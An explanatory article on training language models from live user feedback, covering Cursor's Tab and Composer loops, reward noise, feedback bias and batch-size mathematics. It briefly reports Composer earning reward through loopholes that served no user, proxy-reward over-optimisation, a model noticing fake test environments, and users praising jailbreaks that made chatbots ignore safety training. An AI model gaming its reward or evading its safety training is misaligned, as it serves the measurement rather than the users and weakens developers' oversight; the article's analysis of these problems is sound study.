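# Over-optimisation and noise in reinforcement learning from live user feedback

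## How a model is trained on live user feedback

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model acts and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well the action turned out. Training then makes high-scoring actions more likely. For language models, the reward usually comes from automatic tests or from people whom the developer pays to compare answers. Some developers instead serve a model to their customers, turn the customers' reactions into rewards, and replace the model with an updated version within hours.

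Much of the public information about this practice comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI models. Cursor has published accounts of two training loops. The September 2025 account covers Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. The March 2026 account covers Composer, a coding agent, which is a model that carries out a programming task by reading files, running commands and changing code. Cursor calls the method real-time RL, meaning repeated training of a deployed model, within hours, on rewards computed from real users' reactions. Researchers in robotics and control also use "real-time RL" for a different problem, where the world keeps moving while the agent computes its next action.

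### Tab and its reward

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If the model is confident enough in its prediction, the editor shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

In RL terms, Tab is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response in each situation. The situation, or state, is the programmer's code at the moment of the request. The response, or action, is either a particular suggestion or no suggestion. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is one saved version of the weights, and deploying it means using it to answer users' requests.

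Cursor wanted fewer bad suggestions because they distract people. A more capable model solves only part of this problem, because the code on the screen sometimes doesn't contain enough information to predict what the programmer will do next. In those cases, the model should show nothing. One remedy is to filter its suggestions with a second model. Jain cites a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a rival product, which found that Copilot used a small statistical model to score suggestions from 11 features of the situation and hide any that scored below 15%. Cursor preferred to change Tab itself so that it would stop producing bad suggestions, and this required a reward.

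Jain gives a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns +0.75, a rejected suggestion earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. Let p be the chance that the programmer accepts a given suggestion. The expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive exactly when p exceeds 0.25. At an acceptance chance of 40%, showing the suggestion earns 0.15 on average, so showing beats silence. At 10% it loses 0.15 on average, and silence is better. A policy that maximises this reward therefore makes a suggestion when the acceptance chance is above 25% and otherwise shows nothing. The same construction works for any threshold t: pay 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection, and the expected reward becomes p − t. Cursor's production reward is more complicated, since it also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for the possibility of jumping to another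 place in the code and suggesting more there.

This scheme does not require a separate estimate of p. The training procedure only raises the probability of actions that earned reward and lowers the probability of actions that lost it, though Jain supposes the model may well form an estimate of p internally.

### From reactions to new weights

The procedure belongs to a family known as policy gradient methods. Write J(θ) for the average reward that the policy earns with weights θ. The gradient of J, written ∇J(θ), is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the average reward fastest. The policy gradient theorem gives it as

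∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

where

- s is the state, which arrives from users with some probability P(s);
- a is the action, which the policy chooses at random according to its own probabilities;
- π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the policy with weights θ gives to action a in state s;
- ∇ log π(a | s, θ) is the change to the weights that would make that action more likely;
- R(s, a) is the reward that followed;
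- E[ ] is the average over states from users and actions from the policy.

The formula comes from differentiating the average reward, which is the sum over all states and actions of P(s) times π(a | s, θ) times R(s, a). Only π depends on the weights, and its gradient equals π times the gradient of log π. Substituting this expression keeps π in the sum as a weighting factor, so the gradient is also an average over the policy's own actions and can be estimated from samples. Cursor's logs hold the states and actions, the training software computes ∇ log π, and the programmer's response supplies R. As a simplification, the formula treats P(s) as fixed, although in a live product an accepted suggestion changes the code from which the next request starts.

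Suppose that in some recurring situation Tab's policy shows a suggestion with probability q, and that a single weight θ sets q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With Tab's reward, the formula gives a gradient of q(1 − q)(p − 0.25). This is positive when p is above 25% and negative when p is below it, so repeated updates push q towards always suggesting in the first case and never suggesting in the second. If q = 0.5 and p = 0.3, the true gradient is 0.0125, but no single interaction yields that value. An accepted suggestion contributes +0.375, a rejected one contributes −0.125, and showing no suggestion contributes 0. Training software therefore averages the contributions over a batch, the set of interactions used for one update, before it changes the weights.

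The formula averages over actions from the policy being updated, which are called on-policy data. Once an update changes the weights, the existing logs come from an earlier policy and are therefore off-policy. The plain formula no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient when applied to them. To get fresh on-policy data, Cursor has to deploy the new checkpoint and observe how users respond to it. According to Jain, deploying a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

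The Tab model trained this way makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes on comparable traffic, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the change would then be a fall in rejected suggestions, which is what a reward that penalises rejection should produce.

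### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer's actions are much longer than Tab's. Given a task, the agent produces a rollout, which is a chain of steps. At each step it may search the code, edit a file or run a command, and the result feeds into the next step. The user reacts to the outcome, and the training procedure has to spread the credit or blame over everything the model wrote during the rollout.

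Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Software in the editor records how users interact with the current version of the model, and data pipelines carry the records to the training system. Each cycle collects billions of tokens, the short chunks of text that language models read and write, and condenses them into reward signals, which the training system uses to adjust all of the model's weights. Cursor then checks the new version for unexpected regressions with a set of tests that includes CursorBench, a benchmark the company built from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the tests reveal no significant regression, Cursor deploys the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can deploy several new versions in a day.

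The pace of training depends on quick feedback, and most interactions with Composer are short enough that feedback arrives within an hour of a proposed edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become slower and less frequent as agents work for hours in the background, but also clearer, because users will be judging a complete piece of work each time.

Jackson and colleagues give no formula for Composer's reward, but part of it depends on the edits that the model makes. In a comparison between versions, they also tracked whether edits stayed in the code and whether users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages. These quantities are observable, but none of them is what Cursor ultimately wants, which is more productive programmers. The proxy reward is the measured quantity that training raises, and the intended goal is what the developer wants the model to achieve. Jackson and colleagues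 argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. The argument is correct, but it depends on that condition, and Composer has at times earned reward through loopholes that served no user. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from users' reactions while it works, lists as an established hazard that optimising a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward.

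### Simulated environments and live users

Live feedback supplements training in simulated environments, where coding models do most of their learning. In these environments, the developer sets up a copy of a codebase, gives the agent a task and scores the result automatically. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system that samples a problem, runs a group of rollouts that attempt it in different ways, and updates the model's weights according to the quality of the solutions.

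Comparing a group of attempts at the same problem separates the quality of each attempt from the difficulty of the problem. If eight rollouts tackle the same bug and three succeed, those three were better than average for that bug, however hard it was. A live user makes a request once and reacts to one response, so there is no group to compare. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an open reproduction of Tab's method, gives this as the reason for abandoning group comparison. The developers switched to an algorithm that uses each reward directly and limits the size of every update, and they accepted more random variation in return. They didn't have enough users to test the result, so they used a language model to grade the completions. Under that grader, a small model's score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. The experiment shows that learning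 without groups can work when the feedback comes from a fairly consistent judge, but human users may be less consistent.

A developer who trains on live feedback also loses the ability to replay a task. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on what current training leaves out, gives the example of a repository that lacks a feature. A thousand copies of an agent can try to add the feature in parallel, each in an identical container. But nobody can rerun a customer's afternoon a thousand times with one decision changed to find out which decision mattered.

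Training on live users means the developer does not have to simulate them. Jackson and colleagues observe that simulating a computer is fairly easy, but simulating the person who directs the agent is hard, and any artificial user introduces modelling errors into training. Simulated computers are also imperfect. Federico Cassano, who worked on Composer, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that environments must resemble a user's machine as closely as possible, partly because the model can sometimes detect a fake one. Live training removes the difference between simulated and real machines because the model is trained under the same conditions in which it is used.

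Real users' reactions are also hard to interpret. Clicks, copies and skips are easy to collect in bulk, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point to two difficulties. The data contain no definite negatives, because a missing click does not establish that the answer was bad. And some responses are more likely than others to draw a reaction, which distorts the sample.

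A developer can also limit how far training moves the model, whether the rewards come from simulations or from users. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy q and a reference policy p, often the model as it stood before training, it is

KL(q ∥ p) = E[ −log( p(x) / q(x) ) ]

with the average taken over responses x from the trained policy. It is zero when both policies give every response the same probability, and it grows as they separate. Suppose the reference policy shows a suggestion half the time in some situation and the trained policy shows it 80% of the time. The divergence in that situation is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. In training Composer 2, Cursor used a KL term to restrain the policy. RLinf's developers did without one and relied on small update steps to keep the model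 from losing what it already knew. Whether Composer's live loop includes such a restraint, Jackson and colleagues do not mention.

### Other systems that learn from use

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed open description of a comparable system. The system trains an AI assistant on whatever follows each of its actions, such as a user's reply or an error message. A second model, the judge, scores each action several times based on what followed, and the majority score of +1, −1 or 0 becomes the reward. If the reply contains a usable correction ("you should have checked the file first"), the judge also condenses it into a short hint. The system then calculates how probable each word of the original response would have been if the assistant had seen the hint beforehand, and adjusts the weights to bring the assistant's probabilities closer to those. Serving,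 judging and training run in parallel, so users never wait for an update. The Princeton researchers behind the system have no direct connection to the team that makes the OpenClaw agent, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*.

In the personal-assistant experiments, one language model simulated a student who wanted homework answers without the formatting typical of AI, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions before the assistant met each preference three times in a row without being prompted. When the three users shared one model, the average was 10.3 sessions, compared with 14.5 for the better of two methods that store notes about the user without changing the model's weights. When each user had a separate model, the advantage disappeared (15.0 against 15.1).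 The system made an update after every 16 samples, whereas Cursor's batches contain billions of tokens. Such small batches can be enough here because each simulated user applied the same easily detectable preference in every session, such as a minimum length of 100 tokens.

Since Cursor's March account, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) have described, in *Echo*, a code-completion system at Tencent that learns from live users without RL. When the model is asked for a completion, Echo records the code before and after the gap, waits until the programmer has moved on, and takes whatever code then fills the gap as the correct answer. Another language model trims that code to the length of a sensible suggestion, and the completion model trains on the result. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Dong and colleagues prefer this signal to a reward, which only grades a response, because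 the corrected code contains the better response. The method assumes that the code programmers leave in place is correct.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated training. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2 and inserted written hints at the point where a rollout went wrong, a technique close to the one in OpenClaw-RL. *Introducing Composer 2.5* does not mention the live loop, so the March post remains the source for how Cursor trains Composer on live user feedback.

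### Cursor's claims about noise and old data

Jackson and colleagues say in that post that a short cycle matters to them because it keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Even with on-policy data, they write, the objective is noisy, and progress shows only with large batches. Off-policy data would make this harder and raise the chance of "over-optimizing behaviors past the point where they stop improving the objective".

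Cursor's post gives no batch size, no estimate of the noise and no experiment with older data to support these claims, so they rest on the word of engineers describing a system that outsiders cannot inspect. In the last claim, the objective is the measured reward, so the feared overshoot would show up in Cursor's own numbers. A model that keeps gaining measured reward while its users are worse off is a different problem, because those numbers would keep improving.

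## Why live user feedback is noisy

A user's reaction depends on much besides the quality of the response. One programmer accepts a suggestion that another would dismiss, and a third misses it because they are looking at a different window. Noise is the random part of this variation, which averages out as more data come in. It is usually measured by the variance, the average squared distance of a reward from its mean. For a reaction that counts as 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The same formula applies to Tab's rewards of +0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, because they are also 1 apart.

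### Users, hours and rare reactions

Users differ in how often they accept suggestions. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), a study of programmers working with GitHub Copilot, participants who had used Copilot before accepted 37.6% of its suggestions (± 15.3 points), and newcomers accepted 29.3% (± 13.7). If the ± figures are standard deviations across participants, differences between the experienced users explain about a tenth of the variance in their decisions to accept or reject suggestions (0.153² ≈ 0.023, out of 0.376 × 0.624 ≈ 0.235), and the rest is variation among each person's own decisions.

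Users also want different things from the same request. For *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected complaints and corrections from real conversations and had a language model judge which of them would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model judged that only 47.9% would. One user, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. That correction helps the model serve that person, but a developer can learn little from it about how a shared model should answer the next request for pasta.

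The mix of users changes with the hour and the day. According to *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), programmers accepted 23.5% of Copilot's suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours. The time itself had little effect compared with whether people were working at their usual times, and those who normally coded only on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions when they worked at a weekend. If a loop updates the model every few hours, each batch comes from a single part of the week, so collecting more interactions in those hours does not average this variation away. On the Copilot figures, acceptance would rise by about 11% between a weekday and Saturday with no change in the model.

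Explicit reactions are rare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, a heart emoji that about 0.1% of its messages receive. They compared versions on at least a million prompts each. A moderately trained version raised the rate by 9.7%, from about 1,000 to 1,097 reactions per million prompts. The standard error of that difference is about 46 reactions, so the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from under 1% to about 19%. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned whole users to each version, and one user can send many prompts.

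A yes-or-no reaction also leaves out what was wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much this matters by planting errors in good answers and asking language models to repair them. Explaining the fix to a small model, Qwen3-8B, raised its repair rate by 31.6 percentage points, while telling it only that the answer was wrong raised the rate by 10.3 points.

Coding agents add a further difficulty because one reaction covers thousands of tokens. In Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor applies the final reward to every token the model wrote, including its summaries of its own progress during long tasks. A careless step in a successful rollout therefore receives the same reward as the step that solved the problem. Suppose one token in 1,000 decided the outcome. The other 999 contribute terms to the gradient that average zero over many rollouts but are rarely zero in a single one. If those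 terms are independent and similar in size, their sum is typically about 32 times as large as one of them (√999 ≈ 32). The training system must therefore average many rollouts to distinguish the useful term from this noise.

Users may respond late or not at all, so the developer has to decide how long to wait and how to interpret a missing response. RLinf's open version of the Tab method records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or lets ten seconds pass without pressing Tab. It therefore records the same result for a programmer who was interrupted by a phone call as for one who saw a bad suggestion. Composer's developer faces the same decisions, since its users may take up to an hour to react.

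### The difficulty of the task

An excellent attempt at a hard task can earn less reward than a mediocre attempt at an easy one. The group comparisons used in simulated training correct for this by subtracting a baseline from the reward. Let b(s) be any number that depends on the situation s but not on the action. For a given situation, averaging over the policy's actions gives

E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · b(s) ] = b(s) · Σ ∇π(a | s, θ) = 0

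because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0. Subtracting b(s) therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged. If b(s) is the average reward for the task, the remainder measures how much better or worse the attempt was than usual for that task. The group's own average serves as the estimate.

Live feedback offers no such group. Cursor does not spell out the consequence, but it follows from the set-up: unless the developer has another estimate of the task's difficulty, that difficulty stays in the reward as noise. The law of total variance gives the size of this part:

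Var(R) = Var( E[R | task] ) + E[ Var(R | task) ]

The term Var( E[R | task] ) is the variance between tasks, or how much the average reward differs from one task to another. The term E[ Var(R | task) ] is the average variance within a task, or how much the reward varies when the task is fixed.

Suppose half of Tab's suggestions appear where the next edit is easy to predict, and programmers accept 90% of them. The other half appear where it is harder to predict, and programmers accept 30%. The overall acceptance rate is 60%, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each group's acceptance rate is 0.3 from the overall rate, so the variance between groups is 0.3² = 0.09. The average variance within groups is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 2 = 0.15. Subtracting each group's own average removes the 0.09, or 37.5% of the total. A developer training on live feedback could get part of this reduction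 by training a model to predict acceptance from the code, but only to the extent that the difficulty of the task can be inferred from the code.

Comparing attempts within a group also adds noise. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the comparison gives no signal. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G for G attempts with success rate p, which is 43% for eight attempts at a task the model solves 90% of the time. It proposes replacing the group with a separately maintained estimate of the expected reward.

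Even with a perfect baseline, the gradient varies between tasks because different tasks require different changes to the weights. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) splits the gradient error of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the standard group-comparison algorithm, into variation between prompts and variation within them. The variation between prompts shrinks in proportion to the number of prompts, but extra attempts at the same prompt do not reduce it. Live traffic helps here because it supplies a huge variety of requests. The number of interactions needed for one update depends on the gradient noise scale, which compares the gradient's variance with its length.

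### What averaging leaves behind

Systematic error is a difference between the proxy reward and the intended goal that remains however much data the developer collects. If the average of n independent reactions has noise variance σ²/n and systematic error b, its mean squared distance from the true value is

b² + σ²/n

With σ² = 0.25 and b = 0.05, the noise and systematic terms are equal at n = 100. At n = 10,000, the noise term is a hundredth as large, and 99% of the remaining squared error is systematic. Increasing the batch size further reduces the noise but not the systematic error.

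Live feedback overrepresents the users who react most often. Suppose 80% of users like short answers and react to 1% of those they like, while 20% like chatty answers and react to 10%. If every user sees the same number of answers they like, the second group supplies 71% of the positive reactions (0.2 × 10% = 2%, against 0.8 × 1% = 0.8%). Collecting more reactions doesn't change that share. On Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues found that Love reactions clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bond with the AI. Users seldom rewarded a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the model that predicted Love reactions sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier barely helped.

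Systematic error also arises when only some outcomes receive feedback. For example, if a coding agent succeeds on 800 of 1,000 tasks, and users praise 5% of successes and complain about 40% of failures, the developer receives 40 messages of praise and 80 complaints. Only a third of the feedback is positive, even though the agent succeeds 80% of the time. If a new version fails just as often but its failures are harder to notice, complaints might halve to 40. Half of the feedback would then be positive, although the agent is no better. The training pipeline can also leave some outcomes without feedback, as Cursor's did when it discarded broken tool calls.

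Wang and colleagues, whose study of clicks and copies identified silence as an ambiguous signal, express the problem in a formula:

Y = Y\* × T

where Y records whether the user copied the response, Y\* is 1 if the user liked it, and T is 1 if the user was inclined to act. A copy requires both. People often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a line of conversation, however much they enjoyed it. A reward based on copying therefore favours factual answers.

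Wang and colleagues took three datasets with known ratings and hid some of the positive ratings to imitate missing reactions. A reward model that treated every missing reaction as dislike explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true ratings. Their method, which estimates liking and inclination to act separately, explained 31%, 52% and 79%. The feedback in these tests was simulated, and real logs would be harder to correct because they record only the product of liking and inclination to act. A response that people like but seldom copy can look identical to one that few people like but those few always copy, and telling them apart requires assumptions that the logs alone cannot confirm.

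### Whether real feedback improves models

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from a site where people test chatbots against each other, and WildChat from a free chat service whose users shared their logs. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of these messages contained feedback, but praise was rare. GPT-4o-mini caught only 35.9% of the feedback when asked to find it. Praise was also a poor guide to quality. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and many in LMSYS were attempts to make a model ignore its safety training, which users praised when they succeeded.

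Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that had drawn complaints, either with the complaint in view or from the original request alone. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 conversations of each kind. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more detailed requests from WildBench. With the WildChat data, the scores were:

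| Model | MT-Bench, from request alone | MT-Bench, using complaint | WildBench, from request alone | WildBench, using complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Training on users' complaints improved results on the short questions in MT-Bench but worsened them on the detailed ones in WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. They also tried training only on whether feedback was positive or negative, making praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. This left Vicuna's MT-Bench score almost unchanged and lowered its WildBench score, while Mistral mostly improved.

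Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the grading is at fault. They gave models 1,000 answers that real users had complained about and asked for improved versions. Seeing the complaint raised the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. They then asked a stronger model to choose the better answer in cases where only the version written with the complaint had resolved the issue. It chose that version in only 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's.

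This result casts doubt on the head-to-head comparisons in which Liu and colleagues found little benefit from complaints. But it has two weaknesses. On the real conversations, the automatic check for whether an issue was resolved agreed only weakly with human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the experiment changed answers without training any model. GPT-4 also graded the models that Liu and colleagues trained, so biased grading might explain part of the WildBench loss, but it would not easily explain why the complaint-trained models did better on MT-Bench under the same grader.

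Two other studies did train on real conversations and report gains. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a model compares its original response with what it would have written after seeing the user's next message. Training on WildChat this way improved alignment and instruction following on standard benchmarks. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports improvements, measured user by user, from training on written feedback. It used a fixed dataset and leaves a live loop to future work. Both methods use the text of users' messages, which carries far more information than a bare acceptance or rejection.

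### Rewards that flip at random

El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, model a simple kind of unreliable feedback. Each response has a true reward r\* of 1 or 0, but the training system sees a version that is sometimes wrong. A true 0 appears as 1 with probability ρ⁺, and a true 1 appears as 0 with probability ρ⁻. The average observed reward is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · r\*

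With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, a good response earns 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.1. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but the good response still scores higher. More data would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not widen it. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, under a fixed KL penalty, the policy then settles at a lower success rate than it would with clean rewards. This happens because the smaller reward gap carries less weight against the penalty.

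If the flip rates are known, subtracting ρ⁺ from the observed reward and dividing by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ restores the correct average, although individual rewards remain as unreliable as before. In the example, an observed 1 becomes about 1.29 and an observed 0 becomes about −0.14. The corrected reward then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction on small models solving school mathematics problems, using a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the group's spread. With those flip rates, Qwen3-0.6B reached 69.4% accuracy without the correction, 71.2% with it, and 74.3% under clean rewards. At flip rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the correction raised accuracy from 48.4% to 56.3%. They also trained with existing reward models, estimating the flip rates from problems with known answers. One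 of these reward models rejected 39% of correct solutions, and correcting for its errors raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, the gains were at most 1.5 points.

Some of the improvement may not come from removing errors. With the milder flip rates, the corrected Llama model reached 71.0%, above the 65.7% it achieved with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a form of regularisation. They used one pair of flip rates for all prompts, so once the algorithm subtracts the group average, the correction only multiplies every reward by the same constant. The gain might instead come from this scaling, which gives the reward more weight against the KL penalty and could help even when the rewards are clean.

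To apply the correction to live feedback, the developer would have to estimate the flip rates from a sample of responses whose true quality is known. The rates would also have to be the same for every response to a given request, and they may not be. Users may accept 70% of wrong fixes that look plausible but only 60% of correct fixes that look odd. The wrong fixes would then receive a higher average reward, and rescaling the rewards would not correct the order.

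## Why noisy feedback needs large batches

Averaging over a larger batch reduces the noise in the gradient estimate, and the batch size needed depends on how large that noise is compared with the true gradient. The true gradient shrinks as easy improvements run out, so later updates need more data than early ones.

### The gradient noise scale

Suppose a batch contains B independent interactions, and consider a single weight. Interaction i contributes a gradient gᵢ, whose mean is the true gradient and whose variance is σ². The variance of a sum of independent numbers is the sum of their variances, here Bσ². Dividing the sum by B divides its variance by B²:

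Var( (g₁ + … + g_B) / B ) = Bσ² / B² = σ² / B

The typical error is the square root of this variance, so halving the error takes four times as many interactions. This holds only if the interactions are independent. Successive requests from one programmer resemble each other, so 100,000 requests from 1,000 people carry less information than one request each from 100,000 people.

The same calculation applies to each of a model's billions of weights. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the gradient from one interaction. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of all the gradient's components. If G is the true gradient, the average squared distance between the batch gradient and G is tr(Σ)/B. Dividing by the squared length of G expresses this error relative to the signal:

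relative squared error = ( tr(Σ) / |G|² ) / B

The gradient noise scale is tr(Σ)/|G|². When the batch size equals the noise scale, the average squared error of the gradient estimate equals the squared length of the true gradient. This error is inversely proportional to batch size, so a batch ten times larger has a tenth of the squared error.

### A worked example with Tab

Return to the simplified Tab policy with one adjustable weight and a 0.5 probability of showing a suggestion. An accepted suggestion contributes +0.375 to the gradient, a rejected one −0.125, and silence 0, so the true gradient at an acceptance chance p is

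G = 0.25 × (p − 0.25)

At p = 0.35 this is 0.025. The average squared contribution is 0.5 × (0.35 × 0.375² + 0.65 × 0.125²) ≈ 0.0297. Subtracting G² = 0.000625 leaves a variance of about 0.0291, and dividing this by G² gives a noise scale of 46.5 interactions. The same steps for any p give

noise scale = (p + 0.125) / (p − 0.25)² − 1

| Acceptance chance | Advantage of showing over silence | True gradient | Variance of one contribution | Noise scale |
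|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.0291 | about 46 |
| 27% | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.0247 | about 990 |
| 26% | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0241 | about 3,850 |

From the first row to the second, the advantage falls to a fifth of its size and the noise scale rises 21-fold. The variance hardly changes, so the data needed grow roughly with the inverse square of the advantage. The improvement is also smaller, because showing the right suggestion gains only a fifth as much reward at p = 0.27 as at p = 0.35.

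A batch that is too small often moves the weight the wrong way. By the normal approximation, a batch of 46 interactions gives a gradient with the wrong sign about 16% of the time when p = 0.35, and about 41% of the time, which is close to chance, when p = 0.27.

These batch sizes are tiny compared with Tab's traffic, which is about 25 million requests every hour and a half at the 400 million a day that Jain reports. But they are for a single situation, and a real model has to learn what to do in a vast number of them. If the 35% situation accounts for one request in 10,000 and has a weight of its own, collecting enough relevant interactions takes about 475,000 requests. At an acceptance chance of 27%, it takes nearly 10 million. A neural network needs fewer requests to the extent that similar situations share weights, because a user's reaction in one then helps it learn the others.

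The policy's behaviour also affects the noise. If it shows a suggestion only 5% of the time, the noise scale at p = 0.35 rises from 46 to 474. The policy gets no feedback when it shows nothing, so at this rate it needs about ten times as much traffic to learn that it should make the suggestion.

### More examples or more updates

The noise scale also determines how far to move the weights. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei derived the rule in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). They describe training as lowering a loss L, which here is the average reward with its sign reversed. After a step of size ε along the batch gradient, the expected loss is approximately

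L − ε|G|² + ½ε² ( GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B )

where H, the Hessian, measures the curvature of the loss. The second term is the gain from moving in the right direction. The last term is the cost of going too far, and noise adds to it. The step that minimises the expected loss is

ε_best = ε_max / (1 + N/B)

where ε_max is the best step with a noiseless gradient and N = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG). If the curvature is equal in every direction, N reduces to the simple noise scale tr(Σ)/|G|². The improvement from one update has the same form:

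improvement = (largest possible improvement) / (1 + N/B)

A batch a tenth the size of the noise scale gives 9% of the possible improvement, a batch equal to it gives 50%, and one ten times as large gives 91%. Enlarging a small batch therefore increases the improvement almost in proportion, while enlarging a large one adds little. The formula also shows that noise can cause overshoot, because a step more than twice the best size raises the expected loss, and the best size is smaller when the gradient is noisier. So a step that suits a large batch can make the model worse when the batch is small, even if every interaction comes from the current policy.

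Over a whole training run, the choice of batch size trades the number of updates S against the number of examples E:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, where E_min is the number of examples needed with very small batches and S_min is the number of updates needed with very large ones. McCandlish and colleagues expected this ratio to be close to the noise scale averaged over training.

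Suppose a developer needs at least 100 updates to reach some target, however large the batches, and at least a million examples, however small the batches. The critical batch size is the second minimum divided by the first, or 10,000. At that batch size, training takes 200 updates and 2 million examples, twice each minimum. Batches of 1,000 take 1,100 updates but only 1.1 million examples. Batches of 100,000 take 110 updates and 11 million examples.

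### Measurements of the noise scale

A developer can estimate the noise scale during training without knowing the true gradient. The average squared length of a batch gradient is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so measuring it at two batch sizes gives two equations that can be solved for |G|² and tr(Σ). If the squared length averages 0.011 for batches of 100 and 0.002 for batches of 1,000, then tr(Σ) is 1, |G|² is 0.001 and the noise scale is 1,000. The measurement takes almost no extra computation when many processors share the work, because each one already computes a small-batch gradient before the system averages these into a large-batch gradient. *OpenGNS* (2026), a dataset of noise-scale measurements for vision, language and diffusion models, uses this method. Cursor could apply it to its live loops, but it doesn't give a noise scale in either of its posts about them.

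McCandlish and colleagues compared the simple noise scale with the critical batch size that they found by training at many batch sizes. Averages from their 2018 measurements include:

| Task | Noise scale | Critical batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing images of house numbers (autoencoder) | 2 | 40 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Atari games, in frames | 1,000–20,000 | 400–8,000 |
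| Dota 2, one against one, in frames | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Dota 2, five against five, in frames | 24,000,000 | over 8,000,000 (estimate) |

The noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, across tasks whose batch sizes differed by far more than that. The critical batch size typically grew at least tenfold during a run, as the gradient shrank.

Later work found limits to the prediction. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) estimated the noise scale for RL algorithms that learn to predict future reward instead of following a policy gradient, and found that it correlated little with the best batch size. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, argues that treating the noise scale as the critical batch size rests on strong assumptions. It instead measures the critical batch size directly and enlarges the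 batch as that size grows. In pretraining, where a model learns to predict text, this schedule slightly improved a 1-billion-parameter model while using 43% fewer updates.

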